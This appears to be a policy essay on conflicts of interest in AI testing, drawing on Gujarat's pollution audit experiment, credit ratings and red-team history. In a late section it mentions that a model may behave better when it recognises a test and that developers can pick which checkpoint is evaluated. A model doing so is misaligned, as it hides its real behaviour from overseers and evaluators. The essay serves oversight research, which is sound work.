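- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned more. The most accurate half got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

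Late in the second year, the colleges also rechecked some plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. The table shows the approximate share of readings within the legal limits.

| | Auditors' readings | Rechecks | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old rules | 84.5% | 55.7% | 28.8 points |
| New rules | 66.9% | 61.5% | 5.4 points |

The new rules therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. In the old reports on dust from boiler chimneys, auditors reported 73% of readings as just under the limit, between 75% and 100% of it. The rechecks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors in both directions, so the pattern suggests that auditors misreported deliberately.

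In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once, so the researchers could compare each firm with itself. Over the two years, a firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. Better auditors therefore don't explain the improvement. This result matters most for red teams because it shows that the same organisations reported differently when their incentives changed.

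About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new rules than at plants under the old ones. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network behind the study, describes this as a 28% cut in air and water pollutants. The paper found no clear effect on air pollution alone. Part of the difference also comes from a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1% of readings, the effect shrank by almost half.

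Honest reports reduced pollution because a regulator was ready to act on them. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were the most likely to face severe penalties. Plants at more than ten times the limit faced a closure warning or utility disconnection in over 70% of cases, compared with under 10% for plants just above the limit.

### Which part of the reform worked

The researchers had too few plants to test each of the four changes separately, so they tested them as a package, though they found some clues about the effects of individual changes. Reported pollution jumped at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Auditors who had recently had a reading rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old rules. The researchers thought higher pay alone would have done little, because an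 auditor nobody checks can simply keep the extra money.

The experiment therefore doesn't show that random assignment or central payment would work alone. Gujarat has since tried roughly that. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which supported the study, the regulator introduced random assignment and fixed fees in 2015 but had not begun on-site rechecks four years later. Without rechecks, it is hard to tell whether Gujarat's auditors are still honest. Two other states considered similar schemes but made no changes.

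The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "straw-man" and doubted that anyone needed an expensive trial to show that independent auditors do better than ones the plants hire. The criticism is fair about the size of the effect. Gujarat's auditors often sold reports for less than the measurements cost, and nobody has shown that AI testers do anything comparable. A reform that removes 80% of false reports from a corrupt market may have far fewer to remove from a mostly honest one. The criticism applies less to the direction of the effect, and most AI testing still uses the arrangement that surprised the blogger, in which the company being tested hires the testers.

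### Credit ratings and the issuer's money

Credit rating agencies judge how likely a borrower is to repay. They once sold their ratings to investors, but in the early 1970s they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Moody's switched four years before Standard & Poor's (S&P), which let researchers compare ratings under the two payment models.

*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. Moody's ratings were higher while it was the only one of the two charging issuers. The difference disappeared after S&P also began charging them in 1974. S&P's ratings rose by about a fifth of a rating category on average, and only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

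But higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that after agencies began charging issuers, they became better and quicker at predicting defaults relative to agencies that investors paid. The paper attributes this to contracts with issuers, which help agencies get private information. On this reading, S&P's earlier ratings were too pessimistic because it lacked that information.

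This dispute matters for AI because a developer that pays a tester may also give it more access to its systems. Payment could therefore make testers both better informed and more lenient. But access doesn't have to depend on payment, since a law could require a developer to open its systems to a tester that someone else pays.

The evidence from the years around the 2008 financial crisis is less favourable to the credit rating agencies. *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) reviews studies showing that agencies rated asset-backed securities from large clients more optimistically, and that agencies facing competition gave more favourable ratings than their own models supported. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of one agency in which the team monitoring existing ratings was more accurate than the team closer to the business side. This suggests that organisations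 testing AI models should keep their analysts separate from the staff who negotiate their contracts.

The agencies blamed their errors on the complexity of mortgage products. Herpfer and Maturana therefore looked at simpler loans whose interest rate rises when the borrower's rating falls. Under one 2005 loan, a drop from A to A− could have cost Disney up to $225,000 a year. A one-standard-deviation increase in the cost of a downgrade reduced the chance of one by 0.67 percentage points per quarter, about a quarter of the usual rate. If the agencies cared only about accuracy, this cost would not affect their ratings.

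The bias was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients. It also held when commodity prices crashed and borrowers could hardly hide their troubles, so missing information is an unlikely explanation. The bias stayed much the same from 2001 to 2016, and the agencies' settlements with the US government over mortgage ratings did not noticeably weaken it. Bad publicity and large penalties may therefore do little to reduce bias while clients still pay the agencies that rate them.

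The banks that made these loans seem to have known about the bias, because they charged more when a downgrade would be costly. Investors who later bought the loans didn't demand the same premium. Something similar could happen with AI testing, where specialists know how to discount a lenient report but ordinary readers of a system card don't.

Having investors instead of issuers pay for credit ratings can create a new bias. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) gives preliminary evidence that investor-paid raters lean towards what their clients want, though less so when a company's investors are sophisticated. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, accepts that issuers shop for high ratings but argues that ending issuer payment would not by itself make ratings more accurate.

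### Financial auditing after Enron

The energy company Enron collapsed in 2001 after misleading investors about its finances. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had been earning $25 million from Enron for auditing and $27 million for consulting, according to *Frontier AI Auditing*. Andersen therefore risked losing both fees if it was too strict, and could end up auditing work it had helped design.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. It also created a board to inspect audit firms and punish bad work. The partner in charge of an audit must now hand over to another partner after five years, but the company can keep the same audit firm. Three former heads of the US securities regulator had argued for making companies change firms as well, but Congress didn't adopt the idea. The company still pays its auditor, and a committee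 of its board of directors chooses the firm.

The effect of these rules is hard to measure because they applied to US public companies generally, leaving no comparable group under the old ones. The board's inspectors have repeatedly found too little attention to detail and too much box-ticking. *Frontier AI Auditing* also notes that audits have a weak record of detecting deliberate fraud. The earlier finding that auditors were stricter with larger clients offers little reassurance, since it describes an average from before the scandal, and one lenient audit of a very large client was enough to cause enormous losses.

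The case for rotating auditors is weaker than the case for limiting their other business. Gujarat already required plants to change auditors every three years, and false reports were still common. A plant that chooses its own auditors can replace one lenient auditor with another. Rotation also loses the auditor's knowledge of the client, so Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where auditors need time to learn a company's books. Testers embedded with an AI developer have at least as much to learn about the company as those auditors do.

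The ban on selling other services needs some adjustment for red teams. Penetration testers usually recommend fixes in their reports, and that advice is much of what the client pays for. A sensible rule would let a red team explain how to repair a fault but stop it from selling the repair as a separate job.

### Warnings inside large organisations

Auditors work for a separate firm, but in US aviation the regulator let Boeing's own employees certify much of the 737 MAX on its behalf. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *Frontier AI Auditing* cites internal surveys in which 39% of the employees in this role reported undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences for raising safety concerns. A 2020 law limited self-certification and gave whistleblowers more protection. In-house red teams at AI companies are in a similar position, but they usually have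 no regulator to report to.

Military and intelligence red teams also work for the organisation they challenge. Micah Zenko's book *Red Team* (2015) describes several whose warnings were received very differently. In Millennium Challenge, a $250 million US war game in 2002, the retired general Paul Van Riper commanded the enemy side and sank much of the American fleet in a surprise attack. The organisers restored the ships and restricted what the red team could do, and Van Riper stepped down as its commander. The organisers' need to test other ideas in limited time with the troops partly justified the restrictions, but these also made the final result look better than it was.

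Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a Federal Aviation Administration red team repeatedly got mock bombs and weapons past airport security, and the agency did little in response. The team had plenty of access and skill and reported what it found, but it had no power to make anyone fix the problem.

Red-teaming worked better in the search for Osama bin Laden. In 2011, officials asked analysts who had not worked on the case to challenge the CIA's belief that he was living in a compound in Pakistan. They put the chance that he was there at roughly 40% to 60%, lower than many of the CIA's own analysts did. President Obama heard these doubts and ordered the raid anyway. Leaders can take a red team seriously without following its advice, provided the warning reaches them before the decision and nobody has softened it.

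Zenko's cases can show how an organisation neutralises a red team, but not how often this happens, because people remember an ignored warning when a disaster follows and forget the many that turned out to be wrong.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

Pollution is much easier to check than an AI model. Gujarat had a legal limit for each pollutant, and a second team could repeat each reading with the same equipment a few days later. AI testers have few agreed methods, and two honest teams may get different results because one is better at drawing out what the model can do.

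A recheck is therefore weaker evidence of dishonesty. Suppose a good tester finds half of a model's serious faults on average, and a later check turns up four. An honest tester would have reported one or none of those four 31% of the time, and might look lenient as a result.

Planted faults would get around this problem. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal in which whoever hires the monitor changes something at random and sees whether the monitor reports it. Kalkar and colleagues suggest mixing simulated cases into evaluators' routine work without telling them which are simulated. For frontier models, the developer would probably have to prepare the faulty version, so someone else would need to check that it kept the fault secret.

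The model may also change between the test and the recheck. Pollution auditors had a mild version of this problem, because plants knew when the auditors would visit and could run their filters properly that day. AI developers can choose which checkpoint to submit, and a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Unannounced checks on the version in everyday use would be the closest equivalent to the colleges' visits.

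Random assignment needs a pool of testers who can do the same job. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that dedicated safety evaluation organisations employed only a few hundred people full-time on frontier AI, and many of these organisations specialise. If only two are qualified to test for deception, a developer can easily guess who will be assigned and stay on good terms with both.

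The biggest difference may be enforcement. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities to about one in ten of the plants. No AI regulator routinely does anything like this. More honest AI testing would still inform the public, but it might change developers' behaviour less than honest audits changed the behaviour of the dirtiest plants.

### Remedies that AI proposals borrow

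**Pooled funding and assigned testers** come closest to the Gujarat reform. Kalkar and colleagues base their proposed fund partly on the fees that US public companies must pay to support the audit oversight board. They also point to drug regulation, where manufacturers have paid towards the government's reviews since 1992 but don't decide the outcome. Their fund would keep a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluators could block. The reserve deserves as much attention as the fund itself because the Gujarat reform didn't include rechecking.

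*Frontier AI Auditing* is more cautious and recommends no particular way of paying for audits, because there is so little evidence. It does see promise in having insurers pay, since they lose money when they misjudge a risk. But research on investor-paid ratings suggests some care here too, since an insurer might welcome a gloomy report that justified a higher premium.

**Accreditation** is already becoming law. In September 2026 California created an official designation for organisations that verify AI systems, though it doesn't require any developer to use one. Kalkar and colleagues point out that neither the criteria nor the institutions for certifying AI evaluators exist yet. Gujarat's auditors all had certificates, so a licence probably does little unless someone inspects the work and can revoke the licence. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to examine a mix of randomly selected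 and high-stakes evaluations, and to stop giving new work to evaluators with serious or repeated failings.

**A duty to respond** to audits also has a precedent in Gujarat. Manufacturers had asked the High Court to end the audits, complaining that the regulator never acted on the reports. In 2010 the court kept the audits and ordered the regulator to take "all necessary follow up steps", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016). The Belfer Center study calls for such a duty for AI, modeled on oversight in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

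Of these remedies, a duty to respond should be the easiest to transfer. It doesn't require a large pool of testers or an agreed measure of danger, because a developer can answer a finding in writing even if it disputes how serious the fault is. Checking that the answer is true is harder and again requires someone to test the model.
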